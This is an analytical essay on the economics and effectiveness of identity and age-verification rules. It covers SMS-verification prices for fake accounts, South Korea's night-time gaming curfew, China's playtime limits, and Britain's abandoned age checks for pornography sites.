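Researchers at Cambridge built an index that tracks the daily price of a text-message verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries (*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, *Science*, 2025). They found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. They chose sellers who published price and stock data openly and whose verifications were of similar quality. The index uses four sellers at a time and keeps the others in reserve, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds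 of online platforms*, although an earlier description quoted in beSpacific's *The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index* gives the number as five.

The prices below are averages across platforms from July 2024 to July 2025. The last two columns are simple arithmetic. The final column shows how many comments an account must post to cover its price, assuming each comment earns about five cents, based on an earlier finding that about ten dollars buys 200 fake comments.

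| Country of the phone number | Price of one verification | Price of 1,000 | Comments needed to recover the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 | 99 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 | 65 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 | 2 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 | 2 |

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. This is plausible, but both countries combine the two, and five countries are too few to separate their effects. Registration rules don't easily explain Russia's price, which is the lowest of the five even though Russian carriers must also record a buyer's identity document. A registration law also can't be enough by itself to produce Japanese prices, because Selecciones counts 166 countries that require identification to activate a line, and the methodology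 page of the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index gives the typical price of a verification as around 50 cents. Prices probably depend more on how strictly shops and carriers enforce the rule, and on what a SIM card costs, than on whether the rule exists.

When the team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, phone numbers from one large seller worked 21% of the time and those from another worked more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference was between cheap virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to block, and physical SIM cards, which look like any other customer's. If buyers pay for failed attempts and both sellers charge the American average of $0.26, a verified account costs $1.24 from the first seller (0.26 ÷ 0.21) and no more than $0.29 from the second.

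Registration in one country also has limited reach. A fake Facebook account opened with a Russian number can post about an American election without most readers noticing. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a seller who wants to pass as local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts, but the team found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. After Russia banned the registration of accounts for third parties, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries.

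### What a higher price proves

A check that people can get around acts as a price on evasion. Someone who wants to evade it will do so if

gain from the account or line > cost of a working one + (chance of being caught × loss if caught)

Registration raises the first term on the right, and may raise the second if investigators can follow the records. The effect depends on the size of the gain. A seller of fake comments at five cents each would struggle to cover the price of Japanese phone numbers, so a rule that raised prices to Japanese levels might put much of that trade out of business, at least where platforms require a local number.

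An extortionist may earn enough from each phone line to absorb the cost of registering it. Suppose that a line lasts for 200 calls before the carrier blocks it, and that one call in 1,000 brings in $500. Each line then earns $100 on average. If registration adds $5 to the cost of a line, the extortionist loses only 5% of the takings. The added cost would have to approach $100 before the business stopped being profitable. The same reasoning applies to fraudulent accounts at AI companies, since one working account may be worth far more than a few dollars to the person using it.

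Prices can also be high for reasons other than a good check. The team thinks they rise before elections because demand is stronger. The index records prices and available stock, so it cannot show how many buyers gave up, or whether those buyers were the dangerous ones. Anton Dek, one of the lead researchers, expects expensive SIM cards to reduce malicious activity, which is likely for activity that needs thousands of accounts. But any price, even Japan's, means that sellers are still getting past the check.

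Mexico could provide a better test than the comparison between countries, because millions of existing lines came under the new duty on known dates in 2026. Researchers could compare Mexican verification prices before and after each deadline with prices in countries whose rules did not change. To study the effect on extortion, they would also need to know how many of the numbers used in reported calls belonged to the person named in the register.

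## South Korea's night-time gaming ban for under-16s, 2011–2021

From 20 November 2011 until the end of 2021, South Korea barred companies from providing online games to anyone under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. The Constitutional Court, which had struck down the real-name rule for comments in 2012, upheld this curfew in 2014. The government dropped it after children had moved to phone games, videos and social media, which the curfew did not cover.

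### How the curfew worked

Lawmakers first proposed a curfew in 2005, but that bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term. A second bill, from 2008, passed after its backers lowered the age limit from 19 to 16, according to *Status and Problems of Online Game Regulations for Juvenile Protection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2015). The National Assembly approved it on 29 April 2011, and critics soon called it the "Cinderella law". It was meant to prevent game addiction and protect children's sleep.

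The law made game companies, not children or their parents, responsible for enforcing the ban. Anyone who broke the rule risked up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won, very roughly $10,000.

A separate law on the game industry made companies confirm each user's real name and age at sign-up. At first, companies could do this with the resident registration number, which contains the date of birth. They then had to shut out accounts belonging to under-16s at midnight. As with the comment rule, companies checked the account owner's identity once and did not check who was actually playing.

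The ban covered games on personal computers but not on phones or consoles, Han reported in *The Spark of 'Shutdown System Abolition' Ignited by Minecraft*. The law required the family ministry to review every two years which games the curfew should cover, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text of the *Youth Protection Act*. Phones stayed exempt to the end, although mobile games were already clearly important when the ban began. They were the favourite of 15.3% of players in 2011, up from 8.4% a year earlier.

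From 2012, a parallel scheme under the game industry law let families set their own hours. Companies had to limit a minor's playing time if the child or a parent asked, whereas the curfew applied to every child under 16 without a request.

The curfew also stopped children who had good reason to be playing. In 2012, a teenage professional had to leave a match in a StarCraft 2 tournament held in France at 11:58 p.m., as Kang recalled in *Shutdown Policy, Let There Be No Second Mistake*.

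### The case for a curfew

Kim and colleagues make the fullest legal case for the ban. They cite a 2011 government survey that classed 22.4% of people aged 10 to 19 as addicted to the internet or at risk of it, against 14.0% of adults. Most of the addicted children went online mainly to play games. In 2009 the culture ministry had recommended voluntary limits on young people's playing time, but too few companies took part.

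The best argument for the compulsory ban is that it covered families who would never use the parents' scheme. Addiction rates were higher in low-income, single-parent and two-earner homes, where adults had less time or knowledge to supervise computer use. A scheme that depends on parents' requests is therefore likely to reach the children who need it least. But the ban also overruled parents who had thought about the matter and saw no harm in a late game.

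They also argued that the ban cost companies little, because the game industry law already required them to check identities. That was fair for Korean publishers in 2011, but it left out foreign companies that had no Korean identity check.

A cost-benefit analysis for the family ministry, cited by Kim and colleagues, predicted that the ban would secure proper sleep for at least 40% of internet addicts under 16. In a separate survey, 72.3% of teachers and 61.8% of parents considered the ban effective against addiction, but only 45.3% of young people did. These figures are predictions and opinions, and adults could easily be wrong about what their children did after midnight.

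### Borrowed accounts and other screens

Children could get past the curfew by logging in with a parent's account or a foreign one. About a month after the curfew began, TechSpot reported that a panel set up by the game news site This Is Game considered the effect on young players "nominal". Press reports and law articles describe the use of parents' accounts as common but give no figures, so the circumvention rate is unknown.

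The difficulty of verifying ages was foreseeable. In September 2011 the Korea Creative Content Agency, a state body, warned that the available methods made it hard in practice to verify a young person's identity. Thailand had tried a voluntary curfew for under-18s in 2003, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Kim and colleagues report that it failed because game companies struggled to authenticate users and teenagers easily used other people's identification. Adults had to take an identity card and a photograph to a post office before they could play during the Thai curfew.

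Kim and colleagues replied that borrowed identities were an old problem, and a reason to check more thoroughly rather than abandon the rule. They added that having to find an adult's details, and knowing that late play was illegal, would deter some children. That is plausible for children who were only slightly interested in playing late. But in the same article they defend the ban as a mild restriction, partly because parents could let a child play late by lending an ID and password. A company cannot tell whether a parent lent the password or the child stole it, so any stricter check would also have stopped parents from giving permission this way.

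They predicted that under-16s would not easily replace online games with something equally absorbing. Within ten years the government said that children mainly went online for video clips and social media. A child who stopped playing at midnight and watched videos until two obeyed the law but slept no more than before.

### What happened to internet use and sleep

Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy*, used a national youth survey from 2011 to 2015 to compare 142,329 respondents aged 15 or below, whom the ban covered, with 101,628 aged 16 or above, whom it did not. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the older group's change since 2011 from the younger group's. This removes the effect of anything that affects all teenagers equally, such as a popular new app.

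| Year | Effect on under-16s' daily internet use | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −3.6 minutes | 0.001 |
| 2013 | −3.2 minutes | 0.011 |
| 2014 | −1.1 minutes | 0.384 |
| 2015 | +2.2 minutes | 0.107 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the ban had no effect. The falls in 2012 and 2013 were probably real by that measure, but they were tiny, and by 2014 the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Choi and colleagues found no change in internet addiction or sleeping hours in any year. Girls, and adolescents with low marks or little exercise, cut their use more and for longer.

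The comparison has two weaknesses. Only one survey year came before the ban took hold, so the data cannot show whether the two age groups were already diverging. The survey question about time online also covered all use, from homework to videos. A child who replaced an hour of games with an hour of videos would show no change, although a supporter of the ban might count that as a partial success. Neither weakness explains away the sleep result, because protecting sleep was one of the ban's aims.

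Critics of the ban often quote a gain of about a minute and a half of sleep a night. The figure usually comes from *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight* (Lee, Kim and Hong, 2017), which called the policy's effectiveness arguable. By comparison, *The effect of delaying school start time on adolescents' time use and health* (Yang and Choi, 2019) found that when Korean secondary schools moved their start to 9 a.m., students slept 16 minutes more on weekdays and 8 minutes less on each weekend day. That is a net gain of 64 minutes a week, or about 9 minutes a night. The gaming ban's gain, on the favourable estimate, was about a sixth of that.

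The minute and a half is an average over all children, though, and most of them would have been asleep at midnight without the ban. In a 2011 survey by the content agency, 10.2% of those aged 9 to 14 played games between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. If the whole gain went to that group, they slept about 15 minutes longer on average (1.5 ÷ 0.102), which a parent might consider worthwhile. So the small overall average does not by itself prove that the ban was useless to the children it targeted.

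The better evidence against the ban is that it reduced play least among the children most likely to have a problem. *Protecting Consumers from Themselves*, a study in *Marketing Science*, uses records of individual players' time and spending. It combines difference-in-differences with matching similar players and comparing people just either side of a cut-off. Total play fell after the ban, but it fell less among heavy gamers than among average ones, and the estimate for the very heaviest gamers pointed towards an increase.

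Borrowed accounts may mean that even the measured fall in children's play is overstated. If the records follow accounts, a boy who switched to his father's account at midnight would be counted as a child who stopped playing and an adult who started. *게임 셧다운(shutdown)제 정책이 청소년의 게임사용시간에 미치는 효과 연구*, a Korean analysis of young people's playing time, found no effect from the ban or from the parents' scheme, the voluntary alternative.

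The industry's claim that the ban was ruining it is also weak. *Protecting Consumers from Themselves* finds that the ban had a negligible effect on revenue because players did not change their spending. The law article *강제적 셧다운 제도의 내용과 입법적 동향* (2015) reports that the domestic games market shrank by about 1 trillion won after the ban began, but players were moving to phones in those years, so the decline alone does not show that the ban was the cause.

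### The 2014 ruling

A civic group acting for students and parents challenged the ban in the Constitutional Court in 2011, and the game industry brought its own case. On 24 April 2014, seven of the nine judges upheld the ban. According to Global Voices, they reasoned that online games were popular and addictive, that playing with others over a network kept children at the screen longer, and that regulating play for under-16s was therefore not excessive. They also relied on the idea that children have less self-control than adults.

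The curfew was easier to defend than the comment rule because it limited leisure rather than speech, applied only to children and lasted six hours a night. Adults also had to pass an identity check, but the separate game industry law required it, so it was a weaker argument against the curfew.

Hwang (2014), in *청소년 보호와 국가후견주의의 한계*, criticised the judges for treating young people only as objects of protection and for giving too little thought to the right of families to decide for themselves. This was an objection of principle, and a court can uphold a law without settling the separate question of whether children slept more. Kim and colleagues explain that a measure has to be suitable for its purpose but need not be the most efficient one available. A curfew that some children obeyed could meet that standard.

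Choi and colleagues' estimate of the ban's effect on internet use stopped being statistically significant in the year of the ruling. Seo compared yearly surveys from 2011 to 2013 and found that both gamers and non-gamers had turned against the policy, the non-gamers mostly in 2013. The ruling kept the ban in force for another seven years but gave the family ministry no reason to find out whether the ban worked.

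### How Minecraft became a game for adults

In 2021 Microsoft was moving players of the Java edition of Minecraft, a building game popular with children, to Microsoft accounts. The new accounts used Xbox Live, the company's gaming network, which South Koreans had to be at least 19 to use, according to PC Gamer's *South Korea is getting rid of its controversial gaming curfew law*. The game was about to become adults-only, and only in South Korea, a year after the president's office had used it to invite children to a virtual Children's Day party.

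The newspaper Asia Economy attributed Microsoft's block to the curfew. According to Kang, in *Minecraft Sparks Debate on 'Shutdown System' Abolition*, Microsoft found it difficult to tell which users the law covered, so it blocked everyone under 19. Han instead wrote that under-19s could not sign up and that under-16s with converted accounts would come under the curfew.

To obey the curfew exactly, a foreign company needed to know which accounts belonged to people in South Korea and which of those people were under 16. It also needed a reliable way to verify children, which the state's content agency had described as hard to do. An adults-only rule is much easier to run, because adults can prove their age with phones and documents they already have, and the company can turn everyone else away without checking any children.

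Excluding a few year-groups in one country was also the cheaper way for Microsoft to comply. An age check and a midnight shutoff for Korea cost about the same to build for ten thousand children as for a million. Minecraft had sold more than 200 million copies worldwide, so Korean minors were a small part of its business, while a mistake could lead to prosecution. Korean publishers had already paid for their checks and could spread the cost over all their customers.

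The law barred under-16s from online games for six hours a night. The company responded by barring them from one game all day, along with 16- to 18-year-olds, to whom the curfew had never applied. No study of playing time would have recorded these refusals as an effect of the ban, because they came from one company's decision about accounts.

People reacted quickly, and about 20,000 had signed a petition to the president's office by 12 July 2021. The total later passed 100,000. Members of both main parties introduced bills to abolish or soften the curfew, and two candidates for the ruling party's presidential nomination supported abolition. One bill would have let parents request permission for late play, legalizing what many families were already doing with a borrowed password.

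### Repeal, and the check that stayed

The education, culture and family ministries announced the end of the curfew in August 2021. They said that many children now played mobile games, which the rule did not cover, and that children spent most of their time online on videos and social media. According to Bahk, in *Korea to lift game curfew for children*, they added that most advanced countries leave the matter to individuals and parents, and that a blanket limit could infringe children's right to decide for themselves. The industry association welcomed the decision and said the system had "choked" the industry.

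Minecraft set off the repeal, but the ban had been losing supporters for years. The culture ministry had earlier warned about the game industry's competitiveness, and other ministries had resisted. The Korea Economic Institute's *Arguments for Individual Choice Gains Traction* reports that two of them changed sides when teenagers and parents began to talk about their own right to choose. Children being locked out of Minecraft was a more persuasive argument for that right than export figures were.

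The National Assembly passed the repeal on 11 November 2021, and it took effect on 1 January 2022. *Shutdown System Abolished from 2022* (Han, 2021) reported that only the parents' scheme remains. It covers under-18s, and game companies with annual sales above 30 billion won must offer it. The new law also pays for counselling for children who play too much and for their families.

The identity check at sign-up remained after the curfew ended. On 27 November 2025 the Constitutional Court upheld it for online games, as it had in 2015. According to Open Net Korea's *Minors' Digital Rights Trapped in State Paternalism* (2026), the majority reasoned that age-based rules cannot work unless companies know users' ages, and that a single check at registration is not a serious obstacle. Open Net, a civil liberties group that opposed the ruling, also summarised a dissent, which argued that some people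 cannot use the approved methods, that identity agencies can leak data, and that it would be enough to check only names and ages, or to require checks only for certain games.

The dissent is more persuasive on proportion. The curfew was the strictest age rule that the check supported, and it has been abolished. But every adult who signs up for an online game still has to prove who they are, mainly so that some parents can ask a company to limit their child's playing hours.

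### China's stricter limits

China went further and has kept its limits. Its press regulator issued rules in November 2019 and stricter ones in August 2021, both covering smartphone games as well as others (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*). The 2019 rules allowed under-18s to play for 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, but not between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since September 2021, minors may play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Companies enforce the limits through real-name registration.

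China's 2019 limits covered phones, which were the biggest gap in the Korean law, but the best-known study still found little change. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023), Zendle, Flick and colleagues examined about 7 billion hours of play from before and after the limits. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. After the limits, accounts were 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in a given week. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything less than a twofold change as unimportant, so they did not read this as a real increase.

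The study's data could not separate children from adults. If minors held 10% of the heavy-playing accounts and the limits stopped all of them, total heavy play would fall by 10%, far short of a twofold change, and a small rise among adults would hide it. The study also covered only games that reported data through one company's software, Unity, and left out many of the country's largest titles. It is good evidence that heavy gaming in general did not collapse, but weak evidence about what children did.

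Game companies had meanwhile started to deal with borrowed accounts, which neither country's registration rules could prevent. In July 2021 Tencent, China's largest game company, began asking for a face scan when an account registered to an adult was used for a long time at night. It treated anyone who refused or failed the scan as a minor and made them stop playing. Tencent's system repeats the check when a child is most likely to be using the account, whereas the Korean system relied on one check at sign-up. But adults who play late have to show their faces to a game company, and a parent willing to lend an account may also be willing to take the face scan for the child.

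## Britain's age checks for pornography sites that never began, 2016–2019

In 2017 the British Parliament passed a law requiring commercial pornography sites anywhere in the world to keep out British visitors under 18. Ministers set a series of start dates, missed them all, and dropped the scheme on 16 October 2019, before any site had to comply. The scheme left a detailed design and some forecasts, but not the years of data on how children responded that South Korea's gaming ban produced.

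### Whom the law covered

An older rule required about 100 video services based in Britain to check ages before showing hardcore pornography. But British viewers mostly used foreign sites, which the rule did not cover, and 23 of the 25 adult sites they visited most gave free access to anyone, according to *Age Verification for pornographic material online* (2018), an impact assessment by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. To close this gap, the Conservative Party promised in its 2015 manifesto to extend age checks to every pornography site. The government introduced a bill in July 2016, and the age checks became law as Part 3 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017*.

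Part 3 applied to anyone who made pornography available commercially in the United Kingdom. They had to ensure that it was "not normally accessible" to under-18s, so a site would not have broken the law every time a child gained access. Under the draft regulations, a site was commercial if it gained from the material, even if only through advertising or users' data, and if its marketing or the share of pornography on it showed that its purpose was to provide pornography. The second condition excluded social networks such as Twitter, where most posts are about other things.

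DCMS estimated that 1.4 million under-18s visited a pornography site from a desktop computer in May 2015, about one visitor in ten. The sites would therefore have had to check roughly nine adults for every child, a far smaller burden on lawful users than Mexico's phone registers imposed. But the estimate is uncertain. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Age verification for pornographic material online* (2018), an official review of DCMS's figures, said the source of the 1.4 million was unclear.

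### Fines, card companies and blocked sites

In February 2018 the government appointed the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), the non-profit body that gives films their age ratings, as the regulator. The Act allowed fines of up to £250,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever was greater. But it let ministers give different powers to different bodies, and the list of powers in the BBFC's *Guidance on Age-verification Arrangements* (2018) does not include fines. The BBFC could warn a site, take it to court, tell other companies that the site was breaking the law, or order internet providers to block it.

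The notices to other companies would have gone to card firms, advertisers and anyone else who helped a site to operate, but nothing in the Act obliged them to comply. DCMS relied on the contracts of Visa, MasterCard and similar firms, which already required merchants to obey the law in their customers' countries. This would have worked well against sites that sold subscriptions. For sites that gave most of their videos away, DCMS listed as an assumption that the threat of losing card payments would be enough.

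Internet providers did have to obey a blocking order, though the government exempted those with fewer than 100,000 subscribers. When someone types in a site's name, the browser looks up its numerical address in a directory, usually one that the internet provider runs. Ministers recommended the cheapest blocking method, in which the provider's directory would stop giving out the addresses of blocked sites.

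DCMS assumed that the BBFC would block between one and 50 sites a year, and the Regulatory Policy Committee found no explanation for that range. DCMS counted several million pornography sites in the European Union alone. The gap is less serious than it looks because most visitors go to a few very large sites, and the Act let the BBFC concentrate on those. But a teenager would still have found an unchecked site by looking a little further down the search results.

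### How an adult would have proved their age

The BBFC did not prescribe a method, but it ruled out tick boxes and typed birth dates. It also ruled out matching a name, address and date of birth, because other people know those details, and relying on debit cards, because people under 18 can hold them. The check had to use information that nobody else could reasonably know without theft or fraud. A boy who used his father's passport would have been using it fraudulently, so a system he fooled could apparently still have met the standard. The BBFC recommended, but did not require, that companies try to stop children from using an adult's verified account.

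The government's announcement, *Age-verification for online pornography to begin in July* (2019), listed several ways to prove age. A visitor could upload a passport or driving licence, or enter credit card details. Another method used the visitor's mobile phone. The main British networks block adult sites by default until the customer proves their age, for example by showing identification in a shop, so a phone without the block indicated that an adult held the contract. According to Inverse, a phone number was by far the most popular method at AgeChecked, a company selling age checks. This method requires the least of the user, but it doesn't verify who is holding the phone.

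People who did not want to give details online could have bought a pass from a newsagent. The shopkeeper would have checked their identification and handed over a card with a 16-digit code, according to The Week's *Porn ID checks*. The first reports put the price at £10, and Inverse later reported £4.99 for each device. The pass would have protected privacy better than any other option, because the shopkeeper had no reason to record the buyer's name and the website would never have seen it. It would probably also have been the easiest to give or sell to someone else, because nobody could have connected a code with its buyer. An 18-year-old could have bought one legally and sold it to a 15-year-old.

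The largest pornography company, MindGeek, which owned Pornhub, YouPorn and RedTube, built an account system called AgeID. According to The Register (2019), users would register with an email address and password, confirm the address, and choose an outside company to check a document. That company would tell AgeID only whether the user had passed or failed. AgeID would store the login in hashed form, meaning scrambled by a calculation that is hard to reverse, with a note that the user was over 18. The user could then log in at any site that accepted AgeID without repeating the check.

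AgeID came close to an age check that reveals only one fact. But users would still have had to trust MindGeek, which would have run both the login and many of the sites they used it on. Hashing an email address protects it better from a thief than from the company that hashed it, since the company can run any known address through the same calculation and look for a match. MindGeek told Inverse that it would not track browsing habits.

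Angie Rowntree, who ran a small American erotic site, told Fortune (2019) that MindGeek could come to monopolise British adult traffic. The company replied that it was not responsible for the law and had developed a product in response to it. The law could still have favoured MindGeek, because large sites can spread the cost of a check over more visitors, and an adult who already has an AgeID account has a reason to prefer sites that accept it.

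### Why the privacy certificate was voluntary

The Open Rights Group's *Analysis of BBFC's Post-Consultation Guidance* explained that the Act let the BBFC judge an age check only by whether it established age. The regulator had power over pornography sites but none over the companies that checked documents for them. Those companies were still subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could fine them heavily. SCL's *Age Verification Dangers*, from a society for technology lawyers, therefore went too far in describing the market for age checks as completely unregulated. One peer, the Earl of Erroll, argued that Parliament had deliberately left data protection out of the Act because it was the ICO's job.

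Ordinary data protection law was a weak safeguard for a list of people who watch pornography, because GDPR fines punish a company after a leak and do little for the people whose names are already public. In 2015 hackers published the customer records of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, and exposed users faced blackmail and broken marriages. Index on Censorship's *No sex please, we're British* (2019) reported that campaigners feared something similar in Britain.

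The BBFC responded with a voluntary certificate for age-check companies. The security firm NCC Group would audit applicants, and the BBFC would let certified companies display a green "AV" symbol. A login system such as AgeID would fail if any of the checking companies behind it lacked a certificate. In May 2019 the BBFC added, in *Regulator advises age verification providers about use of digital wallets*, that certified companies could not reuse age-check data for marketing or to build a digital wallet. But the BBFC only recommended that sites offer a choice of methods, so a site could have offered just one, from an uncertified company.

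The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, objected that companies could write their own privacy rules and then show the auditors that they followed them. It added, in its *Open letter to DCMS*, that a company that joined the scheme and then broke the standard faced no penalty. This seems a fair criticism, although without a change in the law the BBFC could only reward good practice.

Unlike South Korea's comment rule, the BBFC's guidance did not make companies keep records of their checks, which was better for privacy. But without records, an inspector cannot review past checks to see how many went wrong, and has to test the system from outside.

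### The missed start dates

The first start date was April 2018, by the account in HuffPost UK's *Porn Block Ditched By Government After Repeated Delays*. Several more followed.

| Planned start | Position as the date approached |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | The BBFC had been regulator for about two months and was still consulting on its guidance |
| End of 2018 | The House of Commons approved the guidance only on 17 December |
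| April 2019 | The BBFC published its privacy standard only that month |
| 15 July 2019 | DCMS found that it had not notified the European Commission of the guidance |
| Around the end of 2019 | Ministers abandoned the scheme on 16 October |

Britain was still in the European Union, whose members had to send draft technical rules for online services to the Commission before adopting them. DCMS had sent the Act but not the BBFC's guidance. The BBFC wrote to the department on 11 June 2019, and on 20 June the culture secretary, Jeremy Wright, apologised to the Commons. He explained the new timetable in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 20th June 2019* (2019). The Commission could hold the guidance for three months, or four if it wanted to look more closely. Parliament then had about 40 days to object. Including the paperwork in between, the whole process would take about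 six months.

A foreign site facing a BBFC order could have argued that courts had to disregard the guidance because Britain had not notified the EU of it. Inforrm, a media law blog, pointed to a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that German courts had to disregard a law on newspaper extracts in search engines for the same reason. Lord Ashton, a minister, admitted in the House of Lords that the mistake was avoidable. Britain had made the same mistake with the Video Recordings Act of 1984 and had not corrected it until 2010.

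### Why ministers dropped it

Nicky Morgan, who had replaced Wright, announced the end of the scheme in a written statement on 16 October. She said the government would pursue the same goals through a wider law on online harms, for the sake of "coherence", and noted that the 2017 Act did not cover social media. The next day a junior minister, Matt Warman, told the Commons that the change would take "slightly longer" but protect children better, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Pornography* (2019). He also wanted to revisit the Act's definition of pornography.

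The plan for a wider law does not explain the timing. DCMS had published its proposals, the Online Harms White Paper, in April 2019, a week before it announced that the checks would start on 15 July. In June Wright had presented the checks and the wider law as parallel projects and called his statement "an apology for delay, not a change of policy". Damian Collins, the Conservative chair of the Commons committee that oversaw the department, asked what had happened since then. Warman answered that ministers now believed they could achieve more with the wider law, but he cited no new fact. Collins also asked why the government could not start the checks and add the wider law later, and nobody gave him a practical reason.

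Exempting social networks was a serious weakness. Children often come across pornography there without looking for it, and Warman named Twitter as an example. A teenager stopped at Pornhub could have found similar material on an app already on their phone. But ministers had known about the exemption for at least 16 months, because DCMS described it in June 2018. It came from the regulations, not the Act, which let ministers define "commercial basis", so they could probably have widened the definition without a new law. Margot James, the minister who had run the scheme until that summer, reminded Warman that the government had agreed to review the exemption a year after the checks started.

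The notification error is a weak explanation by itself for the end of the scheme, since it had a known remedy. If DCMS notified the guidance promptly in June, the longest possible standstill would have ended in late October. The error probably mattered mainly because it made the scheme easier for the next ministers to drop, though this cannot be proved from what ministers said in public. Theresa May's government fell that summer, and Boris Johnson's inherited a scheme that had not started. Morgan only had to leave part of an Act unused, whereas if the checks had begun on 15 July, she would have had to switch off a working child protection measure.

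Campaigners preferred privacy as the explanation for the decision to drop the checks. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group welcomed the decision because it avoided a "privacy disaster", as quoted in ISPreview's *ISP UK Internet Porn Ban Stalled and Shifted to Online Harms Bill* (2019). Ashton told the Lords that the department had waited for the voluntary certificate, so privacy did cause some of the earlier delay. But he also told them that the June delay was "in no way related to privacy concerns", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, and Morgan did not include privacy among her reasons in October. There was also little public pressure to drop the law. In a YouGov poll of March 2019, only 24% of people knew about it, and 67% supported it once they had heard what it did.

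The BBFC reported no technical obstacle. On the day of the decision, it announced that it had "all systems in place" (BBFC, 2019). The regulator had an interest in looking competent, but James also told the Commons that the age-check industry and the pornography companies had been ready. The legal position was still unsettled, because the guidance had to go back to Parliament, and their readiness did not show that the checks would have worked.

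### Forecasts of evasion

Opponents said throughout that children would get around the checks easily. TechRadar's *'Porn block' reversal sees UK government sued for millions* reported that the government changed course after learning of workarounds such as VPNs. That is unlikely to be right, since DCMS had listed VPNs, file sharing and the anonymous browsing network Tor as risks in June 2018, and ministers went ahead for another 16 months.

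The government suggested that few children would bypass age checks, but the only number in its forecast was for a different technology. DCMS cited research by the communications regulator, Ofcom, which found that about 1% of children bypassed the filters that parents can switch on for a home internet connection. But a child in a home without a filter has nothing to bypass, and take-up was low. At TalkTalk, one of the larger providers, 14% of customers had the filter on in 2015. If the 1% counted all children, and 14% of them had a filter at home, then about 7% of those with a filter bypassed it (0.01 ÷ 0.14). Even that figure would be weak evidence of how many 16-year-olds would bypass an age check on a site they were trying to reach.

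Critics had better evidence that evasion was possible, but none on how common it would be among children. Cat Smith, a Labour spokeswoman, told the Commons that journalists had created fake profiles and passed an age check within minutes. Their test covered one product before launch, and it did not show how quickly the company would have fixed the fault.

The debate also mixed up two ways of avoiding the rule. A VPN would have let a child get past the check on a site that had one, which is circumvention. Encrypted address lookups, which browser makers were then introducing, hide from the internet provider which site the user is looking for, so the provider cannot enforce a block that works through its own directory of site addresses. A child could then reach sites that had refused to check ages, which is displacement. Wright accepted that the change might make blocking by internet providers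 impossible and said his department was asking browser makers to block sites instead.

Lord Ashton said in June 2019 that no site had introduced the checks early, so there was no voluntary trial to learn from. The rates of circumvention and wrongful refusal are therefore unknown. DCMS had foreseen that some adults would be unable to prove their age and that others would stay away for fear of fraud, but it had no estimate of the size of either group.

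James made a reasonable case for the checks even if many people evaded them. She accepted that some teenagers would get around them, but argued that many children come across pornography by accident and that the rule would raise the age at which they first saw it. A seven-year-old who clicks on the wrong link won't use a VPN to get past an age check. The Act also required ministers to report on its effectiveness 12 to 18 months after the checks began, so starting them would at least have shown whether she was right.

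### What the scheme cost, and who sued

DCMS had spent about £2.2 million by October 2019, by Warman's estimate. He described the money as invested, because the later law would include age checks. Running the scheme would have cost much more, about £5.3 million a year according to the impact assessment. That included £4.45 million for the regulator and £0.5 million for payment firms, with most of the rest for internet providers. The ten-year total, with later costs discounted, was £45.2 million.

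DCMS's estimate of the regulator's costs was little more than a guess. It used the midpoint between £1 million, the BBFC's estimate for setting itself up, and £7.9 million, half of what the Gambling Commission spent in a year. This mixed a one-off cost with an annual one. DCMS put no monetary value on the benefit to children, so its calculation could only show a loss.

The estimate also left out the cost to users. AgeID claimed a potential market of up to 25 million adults. If one in ten had bought a single £4.99 pass, they would have paid about £12.5 million, more than twice the annual cost DCMS had calculated. But many of the other checks would have been free, so few people might have needed a pass. The Regulatory Policy Committee blamed the omission on the lack of a clear account of how the checks would work, only weeks before the measure's nominal start in July 2018.

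The companies that built the checks also bore a cost. In June 2019 Ashton had told the Lords that he expected no compensation to be paid, since sites would still have to comply a few months later, but after October they no longer had to. Trusted Reviews reported that AgeChecked, VeriMe, AVYourself and AVSecure went to court to reverse the decision to drop the checks and sought about £3 million in damages. It quoted an unnamed source who called the decision an "abuse of power". On 16 July 2020 the High Court allowed the companies to bring a judicial review, in which judges examine whether a government decision was lawful (5 Essex's *Alan Payne QC and Aaron Moss act for Claimants* (2020)). The permission covered only some of their arguments, according to *High Court Approves Historic Legal Challenge Over UK Govt's U-turn* (2020) by CARE, a Christian charity that had campaigned for the checks.

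Children's charities including the NSPCC and Barnardo's backed the companies, as both groups wanted ministers to use a law that Parliament had already passed. The Age Verification Providers Association reported that a separate group, who said the decision had harmed them personally, began their own case in 2021. The High Court let that case go forward too, which means only that a judge thought it was arguable. Part 3 remained law but went unused until Parliament repealed it through the Online Safety Act 2023, which revived its aim.

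## The return of age checks, 2022–2026

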